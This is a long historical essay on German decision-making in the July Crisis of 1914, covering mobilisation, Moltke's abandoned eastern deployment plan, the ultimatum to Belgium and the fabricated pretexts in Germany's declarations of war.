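Wilhelm proclaimed the state of imminent danger of war on 31 July. The government gave Russia twelve hours to stop its military measures and gave France eighteen hours to say whether it would stay neutral in a Russo-German war. Russia did not comply, and Wilhelm ordered mobilisation the next afternoon. Shortly afterwards he briefly tried to send the army east instead of west.

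### Did the statesmen know that mobilisation meant war?

In the older popular accounts, Europe's leaders tried to draw back at the last moment but could not. Barbara Tuchman wrote in *The Guns of August* (1962) that "the pull of military schedules dragged them forward". Trachtenberg attacked this view in an article of 1990–91, *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914*. He argued that the leaders who mattered understood that a Russian general mobilisation would lead to war with Germany, which was why the tsar hesitated over it and the Russians first tried a partial mobilisation. They ordered the general one once they believed that war was unavoidable. On this reading, the order was a deliberate decision for war.

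The same holds for Berlin. A week before the Russian order, Bethmann had said that a Russian mobilisation would leave no time to talk. Trachtenberg therefore thinks the chancellor gave up control on 30 and 31 July rather than losing it. In the 2017 forum he adds that stories of lost control always appealed to people because they "tended to let the political leadership, in every country, off the hook".

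Herwig goes further and calls the argument from military timetables "specious". He says generals in every capital demanded mobilisation, but their demands "remained without result" until the politicians had decided on war. He also notes that Wilhelm and the tsar each said no to war during the crisis before their advisers persuaded them otherwise. His chronology fits 29 July well but the next two days less well, since the generals obtained a deadline from Bethmann on the evening of 30 July, and Moltke's telegram influenced Vienna before Germany had decided anything.

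The argument that generals set the pace does not require statesmen to have been ignorant of what mobilisation meant. A belief that mobilisation means war can make war more likely, because each government then treats its rival's precautions as a decision to attack. Van Evera builds much of his explanation on this kind of reaction. The belief was literally true only of Germany. Statesmen could also know that mobilisation meant war without knowing the military schedule, and if Ritter is right about Liège, this was Bethmann's position until 31 July.

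Levy, who studied the crisis as a series of choices under constraint, takes a position between the two sides. He found that the leaders had "some room to maneuver, but not much", and less as the crisis went on. 1914-1918-Online attributes this partly to the fear, shared by all the great-power governments, that a major war was bound to come soon. Trachtenberg concedes that the argument that Russia's general mobilisation cut off a negotiation is "largely correct".

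Trachtenberg's main point seems right. Leaders in Berlin and St Petersburg knew that mobilisation led to war, and no timetable forced them to sign the orders. But on 29 July Bethmann could still choose between waiting and mobilising without giving up much, whereas by 31 July Moltke was telling him that each day of waiting might lose the war.

### What Bethmann could have done on 31 July

The chancellor could have stopped at the state of imminent danger of war, which allowed the army to take precautions, and asked Russia about its intentions without a time limit. Falkenhayn himself thought a wait of two or three days was tolerable. The delay would have hampered the attack on Liège, but the chancellor had just learned of that attack and might have asked whether it was worth a war with Britain.

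Bethmann might have gained something by waiting. On 31 July Grey was ready to go further than before. He promised to support a reasonable German proposal and to tell France and Russia that, if they rejected it, Britain would have "nothing more to do with the consequences". This was close to the British neutrality that Bethmann had tried to bargain for two days earlier. The Italian historian Luigi Albertini, whom Trachtenberg quotes, thought Grey had probably not even drafted the telegram making this offer when Berlin heard about the Russian mobilisation. Bethmann would have had to wait a day to use the offer, but he already had a possible proposal, the halt in Belgrade.

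It is uncertain whether Russia would have accepted it. On 27 July Sazonov told the German ambassador that the powers should build "a golden bridge" for Austria-Hungary, and that there must be a way to teach Serbia a lesson while sparing its sovereign rights. On the same day he cabled his ambassador in Paris that Russia would reject any pressure for moderation. He may only have been playing for time. But a Russian refusal would have helped Bethmann, since under Grey's promise it would have kept Britain out of the war.

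Austria-Hungary was a harder problem. Bethmann could have repeated his threat to Vienna and told Berchtold that Moltke had no authority to promise German support. That would have meant an open fight with the chief of the General Staff, which Bethmann could win only through the emperor, the one man who could give the army orders. Wilhelm was a more likely ally than he may have seemed. He had proposed the halt in Belgrade three days earlier, and the next day he would try to overrule Moltke on his own initiative. There is no sign that Bethmann tried to enlist him against the ultimatums.

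Bethmann's assistant Riezler thought that he had "absolutely no talent for dealing with the military" and could not get information out of them. Bethmann was also exhausted, and Riezler complained that they had started work at five or six in the morning for five days in a row. Bethmann could still have refused to countersign a declaration of war, and the search for his successor might have lasted until Grey's offer arrived. He did not try this, and by the afternoon of 31 July his government was asking Russia to give way within twelve hours.

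## Whether Germany could have fought Russia alone

Russia did not give way, and Germany declared war on it on the evening of 1 August. The German army had no current plan for sending its main force against Russia, though it had still had one sixteen months earlier.

### The Great Eastern Deployment

Under the Great Eastern Deployment, somewhat more than half of the active army would have attacked Russia while the rest waited in its garrisons to see what France did. Ehlert and colleagues print summaries of the plan for each year from 1909–10 to 1912–13. Someone wrote "new" in the margin beside the plan in the 1909–10 summary, although the General Staff had drafted a similar plan around 1901.

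The mobilisation schedule for 1909–10 linked each deployment to a political situation. If Russia stayed neutral, the whole army would go west. If France and Russia both declared war, most of it would go west and one army east. If France stayed neutral, the Great Eastern Deployment would apply. If France then joined the war after the trains had started east, the corps still in their garrisons would form a defensive front in the west. So the General Staff had once had a plan for the situation Wilhelm believed he faced on 1 August 1914.

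In the first version, fifteen active and seven reserve corps were to assemble in the eastern provinces of Prussia, from Gnesen to Tilsit. They would attack the fortified line of the rivers Narew, Bobr and Niemen, with the northernmost army going round its end towards Vilna. The staff reworked the details every year. It reduced four armies to three in 1910–11 and went back to four the year after. In 1909 it thought an attack on the fortress of Lomza pointless with the forces available, but two years later it ordered one of the armies to capture it.

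The western half of the plan mattered more politically. The orders for 1909–10 forbade the western commander to violate other states' neutrality without compelling military reasons, as long as France respected it. He might have to enter Luxembourg, but the staff wanted sufficient legal grounds for that. In 1912 the staff added that the troops should avoid anything France could regard as a threat. The General Staff therefore had a way to start a war with Russia without invading Belgium. However, the western commander also had to consider a rapid offensive into France if Germany had mobilised first, so the plan was not purely defensive in the west.

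Railway capacity limited every version of the plan. In 1910 the planners expected such congestion that part of the First Army would have to assemble west of the Vistula and move up later. In the plan for 1911–12 the Third Army's active corps could march on the sixteenth day of mobilisation (17 August in 1914), but the Second Army could not march until the twenty-third (24 August). According to the official German history of the wartime railways, there were only two continuous double-track routes east of the Vistula, and one ran close to the Russian border for long stretches. The army's rules normally allowed fifty trains a day in each direction on such a line. An army corps needed about 140 trains, so the two routes together could have delivered one corps roughly every day and a half. By comparison, the army sent some 550 trains a day across the Rhine in August 1914.

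### Why Moltke gave it up

In Mombauer's account, Moltke ended the plan's yearly updates in April 1913 because it assumed that France would at least at first stay out of the war, and he no longer believed this. In his notes on Schlieffen's last memorandum (December 1912), he wrote that if war began between Russia and Austria-Hungary, Russia would have to mobilise its whole army and would face Germany at once, and France would mobilise at the same time.

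Moltke saw Russia's recovery as a reason not to keep an eastern plan ready. He wanted a quick victory somewhere, and a stronger Russia was even less likely to collapse quickly.

The planners had allowed for French intervention since 1909, however, and in 1912 they wrote that the French could hardly avoid attacking if most of the German army went east. They planned to keep the western corps in their garrisons, with rolling stock ready, until they knew where the French were coming, and then to strike the French in the flank if possible. The 1912 war game, which Snyder suspects was rigged, may have made them less confident in this plan.

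Georg von Waldersee, one of Moltke's senior staff officers, gave a blunter explanation in September 1914. He had favoured a single deployment because it avoided "half measures" and was based on the premise that the main force would attack France under all circumstances. He admitted that the political situation had not been completely certain at the end of July. By his account, the staff had decided in advance that it preferred to attack France, whatever the diplomats reported.

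Dropping the plan also saved work. A second deployment needed its own orders, maps and railway schedules every year, and in 1913 the railway department began rewriting the whole military timetable, which covered some 3,000 stretches of line. The eastern routes were the hardest to improve. Moltke asked again for more railway building in March 1914, but a third double-track route beyond the Vistula would not have been ready before 1918. Neither he nor Waldersee is known to have given the workload as a reason for dropping the plan, though it probably made the decision easier.

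Until the 1913–14 schedule, the staff had provided for French neutrality. In that schedule it wrote that, given popular feeling in France, it did not expect a war against Russia alone. If Russia alone declared war, the Foreign Office would have to force France to say definitively whether it would stay neutral. The staff kept a map of the eastern deployment on file, marked as a study.

### Whether any civilian had a say

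No known record shows that Moltke consulted Bethmann or Jagow before he abandoned the eastern plan. Gerhard Gross writes that Moltke kept the government informed of his operational plans, but that is a general statement. The closest thing to a warning was the memorandum of December 1912, which argued for attacking France first. A careful reader might have guessed from it that an eastern plan had little future, but would not have learned that the army was about to stop preparing one.

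Stein cites the cancellation as an example of war planning restricting policy, since it in effect prevented Germany from fighting Russia without first fighting France. The evidence that the political leaders approved the army's planning concerns the march through Belgium, and it doesn't show that they agreed to give up the alternative.

Jagow's objection to the invasion of Belgium makes the omission more serious. At about the time Moltke told him that the army could not do without the invasion, Moltke was dropping the only deployment plan that avoided it. That plan met Jagow's objection only for a war that began with Russia, but Germany faced such a war in 1914. If Jagow had known of the plan, he could have asked Moltke to keep it up, but there is no sign that he knew of it or asked.

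### The evening of 1 August

On the morning of 1 August Prince Lichnowsky, the German ambassador in London, reported that Grey had asked him by telephone whether Germany would promise not to attack France if France stayed neutral in a war between Germany and Russia. Lichnowsky had said yes on his own responsibility. He also gathered from a remark by Grey's private secretary, William Tyrrell, that Britain would then stay neutral and guarantee French neutrality. His telegram reached the palace in Berlin shortly after five in the afternoon, just after Wilhelm had signed the mobilisation order. Moltke had already left, and Wilhelm had him brought back.

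The best-known account of what followed is Moltke's own. He wrote it in November 1914, after losing his command, and his widow published it in an edition of his papers, so the real exchange may have been less sharp. Others who were there also recorded the quarrel. By Moltke's account, Wilhelm was delighted and said that they would simply march the whole army to the east. Moltke answered that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men, because it took a full year of hard work. If Wilhelm insisted, he would be leading a disorderly crowd of armed men without food. "Your uncle would have given me a different answer", Wilhelm said. Moltke was deeply hurt, but he conceded that once the army had completed its planned deployment in the west, it could move forces of any strength to the east.

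Wilhelm accepted this for the moment and telegraphed King George V. In the message, as quoted by the blog Weapons and Warfare, he said that for "technical reasons" he could no longer countermand the mobilisation, but that he would "refrain from attacking France and employ my troops elsewhere" if the British fleet and army guaranteed French neutrality. Jagow asked the German ambassador in Paris to keep the French quiet for the time being.

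The mobilisation schedule still sent the 16th Infantry Division into Luxembourg at once to secure its railways. Bethmann said this must not happen, since France would see it as a direct threat. Without asking Moltke, Wilhelm told an adjutant to telegraph a halt to the division at Trier. Moltke wrote that he felt as if his heart would break. Back at the General Staff, he refused to sign the written confirmation of the order. A small party had already seized a railway station just inside Luxembourg, and the army had to call it back.

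At about eleven that night Wilhelm sent for Moltke again. King George had replied that there must be some misunderstanding, and that Grey and Lichnowsky had only been discussing how German and French troops might avoid fighting while Austria-Hungary and Russia still had a chance to agree. Wilhelm told Moltke that he could now do as he liked, and Moltke ordered the division forward.

Britain had therefore made no offer that Germany could accept. Historians still disagree about what Grey had in mind, but he had no authority from the cabinet to guarantee French neutrality and had not obtained France's consent. Lichnowsky, one of the German diplomats most eager for peace with Britain, had mistaken a tentative inquiry for a proposal.

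The evening's events are still good evidence about who controlled the army. Wilhelm stopped an invasion by telegram on his own authority, after mobilisation had begun. The chancellor and the foreign secretary wanted to use the supposed offer at once, which fits the view that they would have preferred a smaller war. But neither they nor the emperor had an alternative to Moltke's plan, and they had to rely on his judgement of what was possible.

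### Staabs and the trains

The strongest challenge to Moltke's word came from General Hermann von Staabs, a former head of the General Staff's railway department, who published *Aufmarsch nach zwei Fronten* ("deployment on two fronts") in 1925. According to the popular military writer Peter Tsouras, Staabs learned of the exchange only after the war and regarded Moltke's answer as an insult to his department. He calculated that the railways could have carried four of the seven western armies to the east. Tsouras says that this would have taken ten days. Barbara Tuchman, who made the book famous, wrote that it could have been done by 15 August, two weeks after the order. In 1914 Wilhelm Groener ran the department, and Staabs commanded a division in East Prussia.

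Staabs had a good argument about the first few days. Reservists were still joining their units, and the main movement of troops to the frontier did not begin until several days after the mobilisation order, so on the evening of 1 August most of the western army was still in its home districts. The General Staff could also redirect trains when it had prepared to do so. Under the 1913–14 schedule, it could decide as late as the third day of mobilisation to unload four Bavarian corps at different stations in Lorraine. It also kept a force of replacement divisions that could go west, east or north.

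The ten days are much harder to believe. Even when the General Staff had a finished eastern plan, it did not expect one of the armies to be ready until the twenty-third day. Staabs, writing with hindsight, assumed that the army could run trains closer together and shorten the daily pause in traffic. It did not generally do this even in the west, where it was in a hurry and had better lines. A hastily written timetable is unlikely to have been faster than the old one. Moltke was wrong if he meant that the railways could not take the army east at all, and he had conceded that they could by offering to send troops there later. His claim that they could not do it immediately without great confusion is better supported.

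### An improvised army in the east

Trains could have carried the corps east, but that alone would not have made them ready to fight a campaign. Moltke exaggerated when he described them as a crowd of armed men, because each corps travelled with its own guns, wagons and rations and would have arrived as an organized unit. The difficulty was above the corps level, where army commanders would have needed new orders, maps, depots and supply lines in a region where the General Staff had prepared for only one army. Many of the planners had worked on the eastern deployment of 1912–13 and could have used it as a guide, but its railway schedules were out of date.

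The Russians might also have attacked while the Germans were unloading. The staff had foreseen this in 1911 and told the Third Army to assemble in positions it could defend. The Russian First Army entered East Prussia in force on 17 August, the day the Third Army's active corps would have been ready to march under the old plan. The single German army in the east still destroyed the Russian Second Army at Tannenberg at the end of the month, so even reinforcements that arrived late and in some disorder would probably have been enough to hold the province. An offensive against the river fortresses would have taken much longer to prepare because it needed siege guns as well as infantry.

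The first two or three weeks would have been the most dangerous. France had agreed to attack by the fifteenth day of mobilisation, when much of the German army might still have been on trains or waiting to board them. Moltke had good reason to fear such an attack, and it was his strongest argument on 1 August.

### Whether France would have stayed out

France would almost certainly have fought. The Franco-Russian military convention of 1892 obliged France to use all its available forces against Germany if Germany attacked Russia. Tsouras writes that the alliance only required the two countries to consult each other, but this describes their political agreement of 1891. The French government had ordered mobilisation on the afternoon of 1 August, before Wilhelm spoke to Moltke about the east. When Germany asked whether France would stay neutral, the government answered that France would act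 as its interests required. The German ambassador had instructions to demand the fortresses of Toul and Verdun as a pledge if France promised neutrality, and no French government could have handed them over.

Germany would still have benefited from keeping its army on its own side of the western frontier. France would have had to invade Germany to help Russia, and French commanders had taken care to avoid looking like the aggressor. There would also have been no invasion of Belgium to unite British ministers. British neutrality, which Trachtenberg considers likely in such a war, was a realistic hope, unlike French neutrality, and it did not depend on Lichnowsky having understood Grey correctly.

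### Whether an eastern war would have been wise

Hans Delbrück, a Berlin military historian and not the deputy chancellor of the same name, thought that Germany should have planned for such a war. *Hans Delbrück über den deutschen Aufmarsch von 1914* summarizes his proposal to stand on the defensive against France. Germany would then not have needed to march through Belgium, and Britain might have stayed neutral, or at least entered the war later. His model was Frederick the Great, who had survived years of war against several great powers without destroying any of them.

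Delbrück accepted that this strategy meant a long war. Germany would have had to prepare its economy for one well in advance. The army could not have adopted his proposal in a single evening, any more than it could have improvised the railway schedules.

Moltke's main objection to an eastern offensive was that Russia could retreat and drag the war out. That argument is strong if the alternative is a quick victory in the west, but much weaker if the war would be long in any case, as Moltke himself had told the emperor. In a long war, Germany would have been far better off without having to fight Britain and endure its blockade. In 1915, Germany turned its main effort eastward while holding its ground in France, and it drove the Russians out of Poland without forcing them to make peace. That result supports both Moltke's doubt that Russia would collapse quickly and Delbrück's belief that a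 defence in the west could hold. By then, however, the German army was defending trenches deep inside France and Belgium, and it would have had less room to fall back on its own frontier.

Moltke was probably right to resist on 1 August. Wilhelm wanted to turn the army east on the strength of a British guarantee that did not exist, with France already mobilising. The better time to keep an eastern option was April 1913, when it would have taken the General Staff some months of work each year. With a current plan, Bethmann could have told the British on 29 July that Germany would leave Belgium alone unless France violated its neutrality first. But he would have had to ask for that plan and persuade the emperor to choose it against Moltke's advice. He is not known to have asked, before the evening of 1 August, whether the army could fight Russia any other way.

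## Who wrote the ultimatum to Belgium and the declarations of war

On 29 July, the day Bethmann asked Britain to stay neutral, his Foreign Office sent its envoy in Brussels the text of an ultimatum to Belgium that Moltke had drafted. The surviving drafts of this note and of the declarations of war show what the soldiers and the diplomats each contributed. Many of them are in *Die Deutschen Dokumente zum Kriegsausbruch 1914* (1921), the German Foreign Office's (Auswärtiges Amt) edition of its own files, whose editors identified the handwriting. Karl Kautsky, the socialist who had collected these documents after the revolution of 1918, used them in *The Guilt of William Hohenzollern* to attack the fallen government. He quotes the texts at length, so readers can check his verdicts against them.

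### Moltke's draft and the sealed envelope

Moltke dated his draft 26 July, two days before Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia. He wrote that Germany had reliable reports of a French advance on the Meuse between Givet and Namur, together with an English expeditionary force, and that Germany had to enter Belgium first because Belgium could not stop the advance alone. If the Belgians remained neutral and friendly, Germany would guarantee their possessions and independence, leave when peace came, pay cash for supplies and make good any damage. It would also look kindly on Belgian claims to French territory. If they resisted, particularly by defending the Meuse fortresses or destroying railways and tunnels, Germany would treat them as enemies and let the war decide their future.

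Bethmann, Zimmermann and Stumm made small changes to the draft ultimatum on 29 July. Liège was one of the Meuse fortresses, so Bethmann could see that the army wanted to pass it unhindered, but not that it planned to storm the city within days. His promise to Goschen about Belgium that night matched the draft's terms.

Stumm deleted the mention of an English force because the Foreign Office still hoped that Britain would stay out. Moltke's draft had ended by demanding an answer within 24 hours and warning that hostilities would otherwise begin immediately. Jagow removed this sentence and instead told the envoy, Claus von Below-Saleske, to ask for a clear answer within the same period. A courier took the note to Brussels in a sealed envelope, which Below was not to open until he received a telegram from Berlin.

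The sealed note does not prove that anyone had decided on war, since governments prepare papers they may never use. Moltke's claim about the French is more damaging, because he wrote it before there was anything to report.

### The alleged French advance

Kautsky accused the General Staff of preparing complaints in advance about enemy acts that were not yet possible. The dates support him on this point, because on 26 July neither France nor Britain had mobilised, and the French president and prime minister were still away on their visit to Russia.

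The evidence was no better a week later. The General Staff's news summary for 1 August, which Jagow and Zimmermann both saw, placed French troops opposite Thionville, near Metz and Nancy, in the Vosges and around Belfort, all facing the German frontier. The entry for Belgium was only "nothing new". The summary may have left out secret intelligence, but Moltke had every reason to pass on any report of French troops marching towards Belgium. The only threat to Belgium in the summary was a possible British landing at Belgian or Dutch ports, and Stumm had removed the mention of the British from the note.

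Moltke may still have believed that the French would enter Belgium. On 2 August he predicted that they would march in as protectors of its neutrality once they learned of the German demand. But that would have been a response to the ultimatum and could hardly justify sending it. Jagow nevertheless told Below to assure the Belgians that there could be no doubt about the French plan, whatever Paris had promised.

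### Delivery and refusal

The Foreign Office had a first draft of the order to open the envelope by 31 July, when Zimmermann initialled it. At about the same time, Jagow avoided answering Grey's question about Belgian neutrality. According to the British ambassador's report in *A Popular History of The Great War*, Jagow also gave the impression that Germany thought Belgium had already committed hostile acts.

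Moltke set the final timetable. On 2 August he wrote to the Foreign Office that he needed the Belgian answer by two o'clock the next afternoon and proposed a limit of twelve hours. If the diplomats thought this impossible, they would have to adjust the hour of delivery. They accepted the twelve hours and told Below to hand over the note at eight that evening, German time, and demand an answer by eight the next morning. He was to telegraph the answer to Berlin and also send it by car to General Otto von Emmich at a hotel in Aachen. Emmich commanded the troops waiting to attack Liège.

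The other instructions came from the diplomats. Below had to give the impression that all his orders had arrived that day. An earlier draft told him to pretend that the order was dated the day before, and Frederic von Rosenberg, the official writing it, changed "yesterday" to "today" and back. Jagow added in his own hand that Below might suggest a Belgian withdrawal to Antwerp and offer German protection for Brussels against internal unrest. The telegram also cancelled the offer of French territory, perhaps because it conflicted with a claim of self-defence.

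| Point | Moltke's draft | Delivered on 2 August | Who made the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supposed attackers | France and Britain | France alone | Stumm |
| Time limit | 24 hours | 12 hours | Moltke, with the Foreign Office's agreement |
| Threat of immediate hostilities if no answer came | Included | Left out | Jagow |
| French land for Belgium | Offered | Left out | Foreign Office |

Belgium had given Germany no pretext. On 2 August its envoy in Berlin presented a note saying that the Belgian army had mobilised to defend the country's neutrality and that the forts at Antwerp and on the Meuse were ready. The Belgian chief of staff had told a German officer that the army would also resist a British landing. The Belgian government rejected the ultimatum before it expired. The British note to Berlin of 4 August, printed in *Weltkrieg und Zusammenbruch* (1931), recorded that Belgium had "categorically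 refused" the request.

### The declaration of war on Russia

The civilian chancellor pushed for the declaration of war on Russia, while the generals held back. This reverses the usual picture of 1914, which fits the dispute over mobilisation quite well.

In his memoirs, which Kautsky cites, Tirpitz says that Bethmann insisted on declaring war as soon as Germany mobilised. Tirpitz thought this a mistake, and Moltke attached "no value" to a declaration. Falkenhayn wrote in his diary that he persuaded Moltke to go with him to Jagow on 1 August to stop a foolish and premature declaration, but they were told it was too late. Bülow's memoirs repeat an account by the shipping magnate Albert Ballin, who said he found Bethmann pacing about and demanding the declaration at once, while Johannes Kriege, the Foreign Office's legal director, searched his books for a model. When Ballin asked why he was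 in such a hurry, Bethmann replied that otherwise he would not get the Social Democrats' support.

Tirpitz and Bülow both disliked Bethmann, and Bülow was repeating another man's story. The drafts confirm the haste but not Kriege's part in it. Count Mirbach, another official, wrote the first version of the declaration on 31 July, before the Russian foreign minister had received Germany's ultimatum. Stumm revised it in pencil, and Jagow gave it its final form. The telegrams that Kriege dictated on 2 August were about merchant ships and debts. The lawyers may well have advised that a declaration was necessary, but diplomats wrote this one.

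Other critics accused Bethmann of the opposite fault. A wartime pamphleteer who called himself "Junius alter" complained that the chancellor had delayed mobilisation and so caused "rivers of blood". Both accusations could be true, because Bethmann resisted mobilisation while he hoped for a settlement, but once mobilisation was certain he wanted the war to have a legal form.

The officers had good reasons to object to declaring war on Russia. Mobilisation already gave them what they needed, they did not intend to attack Russia for weeks, and a declaration would make Germany look like the aggressor, which mattered because its alliance with Italy was defensive. Bethmann had to consider the Social Democrats, and the western plan had created another difficulty for him. The army was about to enter Luxembourg and demand passage through Belgium, and he could hardly explain either step while Germany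 was at peace with Russia. The generals had not asked for the declaration, but their timetable probably made it useful to him. The Hague Convention of 1907 also required a warning before hostilities, but this cannot have mattered much to the government, since it invaded Luxembourg without one.

The telegram declaring war on Russia left Berlin shortly before one in the afternoon on 1 August, less than an hour after the ultimatum to Russia had expired and four hours before Wilhelm signed the mobilisation order. Bethmann noted that day that the emperor had agreed to the substance of the declarations, in the plural. In Mirbach's French text, Wilhelm accepted a war that was *octroyée*, which means "granted" rather than "forced upon him". In Jagow's version, he took up the challenge. Because nobody knew whether Russia would refuse or not reply, the telegram contained wording for both cases. Count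 Pourtalès, the ambassador in St Petersburg, asked Sazonov three times whether Russia would stop its preparations, was refused each time, and handed over a note that still contained both wordings. *On This Day*, a chronology of the war, gives the time of the handover as ten past seven in the evening.

At 10.30 that night Berlin sent a telegram, which Bethmann had submitted to the emperor, asking the tsar to keep his troops from crossing the frontier. Sazonov telephoned Pourtalès to ask what this could mean after a declaration of war. Pourtalès supposed that the telegram was a day old. It could have been meant to shift the blame to Russia, but it also fits Kautsky's simpler explanation that everyone in Berlin had lost their heads. The telegram invited a Russian answer, so it fits poorly with Copeland's theory that Bethmann hurried the declaration to prevent a late settlement.

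Pourtalès's report never arrived, so Berlin did not know whether he had delivered its declaration of war on Russia. Early on 2 August Tirpitz demanded written confirmation that the navy could begin operations against Russia. Jagow answered that Russian troops had crossed the frontier and that a state of war therefore existed. Bethmann told the emperor the same, based on a General Staff report that two squadrons of Cossacks were advancing on Johannisburg in East Prussia.

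The government then used this incident to claim that Russia had started the war. Its memorandum to the Reichstag placed the crossing on the afternoon of 1 August. Kautsky points out that the report was timed at four the next morning, hours after Pourtalès had delivered the declaration, and that nobody would have asked the tsar to prevent a crossing that had already happened. Small patrols may have crossed unreported before then, but they cannot have prompted the declaration, since Jagow had telegraphed it by one o'clock.

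### The declaration of war on France

Documents that Kautsky collected contradict his assumption that the General Staff had ordered the Foreign Office to produce a declaration of war on France as quickly as possible. On 2 August Moltke wrote that he did not think a declaration necessary yet. He expected public feeling to force France into hostile action, and he had ordered German troops not to cross the French frontier until the French provoked them. That morning Bethmann told the emperor that Berlin, by agreement with the War Ministry and the General Staff, was holding the declaration back "in the hope" of a French attack.

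The Foreign Office had been more willing to declare war than the soldiers were. On 1 August Jagow had a declaration of war on France drafted, on the ground that France's evasive answer about neutrality left Germany open to attack from behind, but he did not send it. Early the next morning he instructed Baron Schoen, the ambassador in Paris, what to say about French merchant ships when delivering the declaration. A few hours later Bethmann had to telegraph Schoen not to deliver one yet.

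By 3 August the French had not attacked, Belgium had refused passage, and German troops were to cross the Belgian border the next morning. The German government could wait no longer, so it declared war on France and listed the attacks that France had supposedly made. Schoen delivered the declaration at a quarter to seven that evening. The telegram had reached him garbled, and his version relied almost entirely on alleged attacks by French airmen.

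### The bombs at Nuremberg

According to the declaration, one French airman had tried to destroy the railway near Wesel, others had flown over the Eifel hills, and others had bombed railways near Karlsruhe and Nuremberg. The Nuremberg story came from the army. On the afternoon of 2 August, Jagow sent the ambassador in Rome a report from the Third Bavarian Army Corps, adding that France had attacked Germany and that Italy was therefore bound to fight.

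The Prussian envoy in Munich reported the same day that he could find no confirmation of any bombs, and that only familiar, evidently non-military aircraft had been seen. His message reached the Foreign Office at three in the afternoon on 3 August, more than three hours before Schoen delivered the declaration, but nobody withdrew the charge. In 1916 the Nuremberg city authorities published a statement that the corps headquarters knew nothing of any bombing and that all such reports had proved false.

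The diplomats also embellished the army's reports. The military report from Wesel mentioned only an enemy aircraft shot down nearby, and the diplomats added the attempt on the railway. On the night of 2 August Bethmann told London, citing "absolutely reliable reports", that two Frenchmen had been shot while trying to blow up a tunnel at Aachen, but the next day's list of French attacks omitted the story. Jagow had the embassies report that eighty French officers in Prussian uniform had tried to drive into Germany from the Netherlands in twelve cars. Emmich used a similar story in his proclamation to justify the invasion of Belgium.

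Some officials may have believed these reports. The public was panicking about spies and aircraft, and the police chief of Stuttgart complained that people were mistaking "bicycle handlebars for bombs". French patrols may also have crossed the frontier in Alsace, as German patrols did in the other direction. But Germany used unchecked rumours as grounds for war, whereas France had answered the German incursions with a protest.

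### What the drafts prove about responsibility

Kautsky thought Bethmann was only a letter-carrier in the Belgian affair. Moltke did supply the demand, the pretext and the final deadline, and on 2 August he sent the diplomats proposals for a dozen other countries, among them risings in India and Egypt. The Belgian ultimatum is therefore strong evidence that the chief of staff was making foreign policy by the end of July.

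However, the diplomats did not send out everything Moltke wrote. On the same day he dictated a note to Luxembourg, but the Foreign Office set it aside and used its own. Mirbach wrote a mocking comment in the margin beside Moltke's idea of a joint Turkish and Persian campaign. When the military commander in Berlin announced measures against the French embassy on 3 August, Jagow objected that Germany was not yet at war with France. Since officials could reject or rewrite the soldiers' papers, they consented to the ones they passed on, and in the Belgian case they had four days to change their minds.

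Late in the morning of 2 August a fresh warning arrived by telegram from Lichnowsky in London, who thought that Britain might stay neutral if Germany respected Belgian neutrality and treated a defeated France with moderation. Moltke told the Foreign Office to promise moderation towards France without reservation, because British neutrality was so important, but he ignored the condition about Belgium. Early that afternoon Jagow telegraphed Below to open the envelope.

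## Whether a joint civilian and military council would have changed the plan

On 2 August 1914, the day the ultimatum went to Belgium, Moltke and Jagow were still exchanging notes about how to treat Belgium, Britain and a dozen other countries. A council of ministers and officers could have discussed such matters years earlier, but Germany had none. Only the emperor had authority over foreign policy, the army, the navy and the economy. The closest Germany came to such a council was a meeting on 8 December 1912, held without the chancellor, where Wilhelm heard Moltke and Tirpitz disagree about when to fight.

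### A fleet without a part in the campaign

Tirpitz's Imperial Navy Office built the navy's ships, and a separate office, the Admiralty Staff, planned how to use them. Seligmann (2019) writes in *Pre-war Military Planning* that Tirpitz meant the fleet mainly as a diplomatic lever. He thought Britain would make concessions to avoid a war that might leave its navy weaker than those of France and Russia. If Tirpitz was right, there would be no war with Britain, so the officers who planned for one found the work rather unreal.

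German naval planners expected the Royal Navy to blockade the German coast at close range and lose ships there until the two fleets were nearly equal. In 1912 the British dropped this idea and prepared to close the exits of the North Sea from a distance. The next year, as Stein recounts, Hugo von Pohl, the head of the Admiralty Staff, tested an attack on the British fleet in its own waters in a war game, and the German fleet was destroyed. The navy never developed another plan. Only submarines and minelayers seemed useful against a distant blockade, and Tirpitz had long kept the navy from adding more of them.

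Pohl's result also mattered to the army and the Foreign Office. In 1912 Moltke had told Bethmann that he expected to meet British troops in Belgium, and in 1913 Jagow warned Moltke that the invasion would bring Britain into the war. If the fleet could not break a British blockade, the march through Belgium would probably expose Germany to one it could not lift. The army, the navy and the Foreign Office each knew part of this, but nobody was responsible for putting the parts together and telling the chancellor the plan's likely consequences.

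The army and the navy also worked against each other on trade. Moltke had accepted the risk at Liège partly to keep Dutch ports open for German imports. Tirpitz wanted German raiders to be free to hunt British merchant ships, so he made sure that German delegates at international conferences, such as the London Naval Conference of 1909, opposed any rule protecting private property at sea from capture. Seligmann notes that such a rule would also have protected cargoes on their way to German ports, the main concern of almost everyone else in the government. Britain might have ignored the rule in a long war, but it was odd for Germany to risk a campaign for its imports while refusing them legal protection.

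The German navy planned no significant support for the land war. The British troops whom Moltke expected in Belgium would have to cross the Channel, so whether the fleet should attack their transports was an obvious subject for a joint meeting.

### Promises between Berlin and Vienna

Austria-Hungary was supposed to attack Russia while most of the German army was in France. The Austrians would have preferred to send their main force against Serbia and let Germany hold off the Russians. Seligmann argues that the two general staffs should have made resolving this conflict a priority, but they kept their conversations vague. Moltke feared that the Austrians would stay on the defensive if they knew how little help they would get.

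Günther Kronenbitter follows the correspondence between Moltke and Conrad in the volume by Ehlert and colleagues. In the spring of 1908 the Austro-Hungarian foreign minister, Count Aehrenthal, refused to let Conrad write to Moltke, but changed his mind in December during a crisis over Bosnia. From January 1909 the two chiefs of staff exchanged letters. Moltke explained the order of the campaigns but kept the western deployment plans to himself. The Austrians would have to hold back the Russians for about forty days with the help of thirteen German divisions. Moltke promised that these divisions would attack towards the river Narew, and Conrad promised to advance north between the Vistula and the Bug. Kronenbitter finds that each man promised more than he could deliver.

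In May 1912 Blasius Schemua, who had temporarily replaced Conrad, asked Moltke for a definite statement about the Narew attack and got no answer. In November Moltke told him that he hoped to defeat France in four to five weeks and might then be able to send more divisions east. Schemua replied that he doubted this schedule. Any German minister could have raised the same doubt if Moltke had presented the schedule to a council. The two armies held no joint exercises and arranged no joint command for the eastern front. In September 1914 the Russians drove the Austro-Hungarian army out of most of Galicia, a defeat Seligmann sees as a result of the allies' vagueness.

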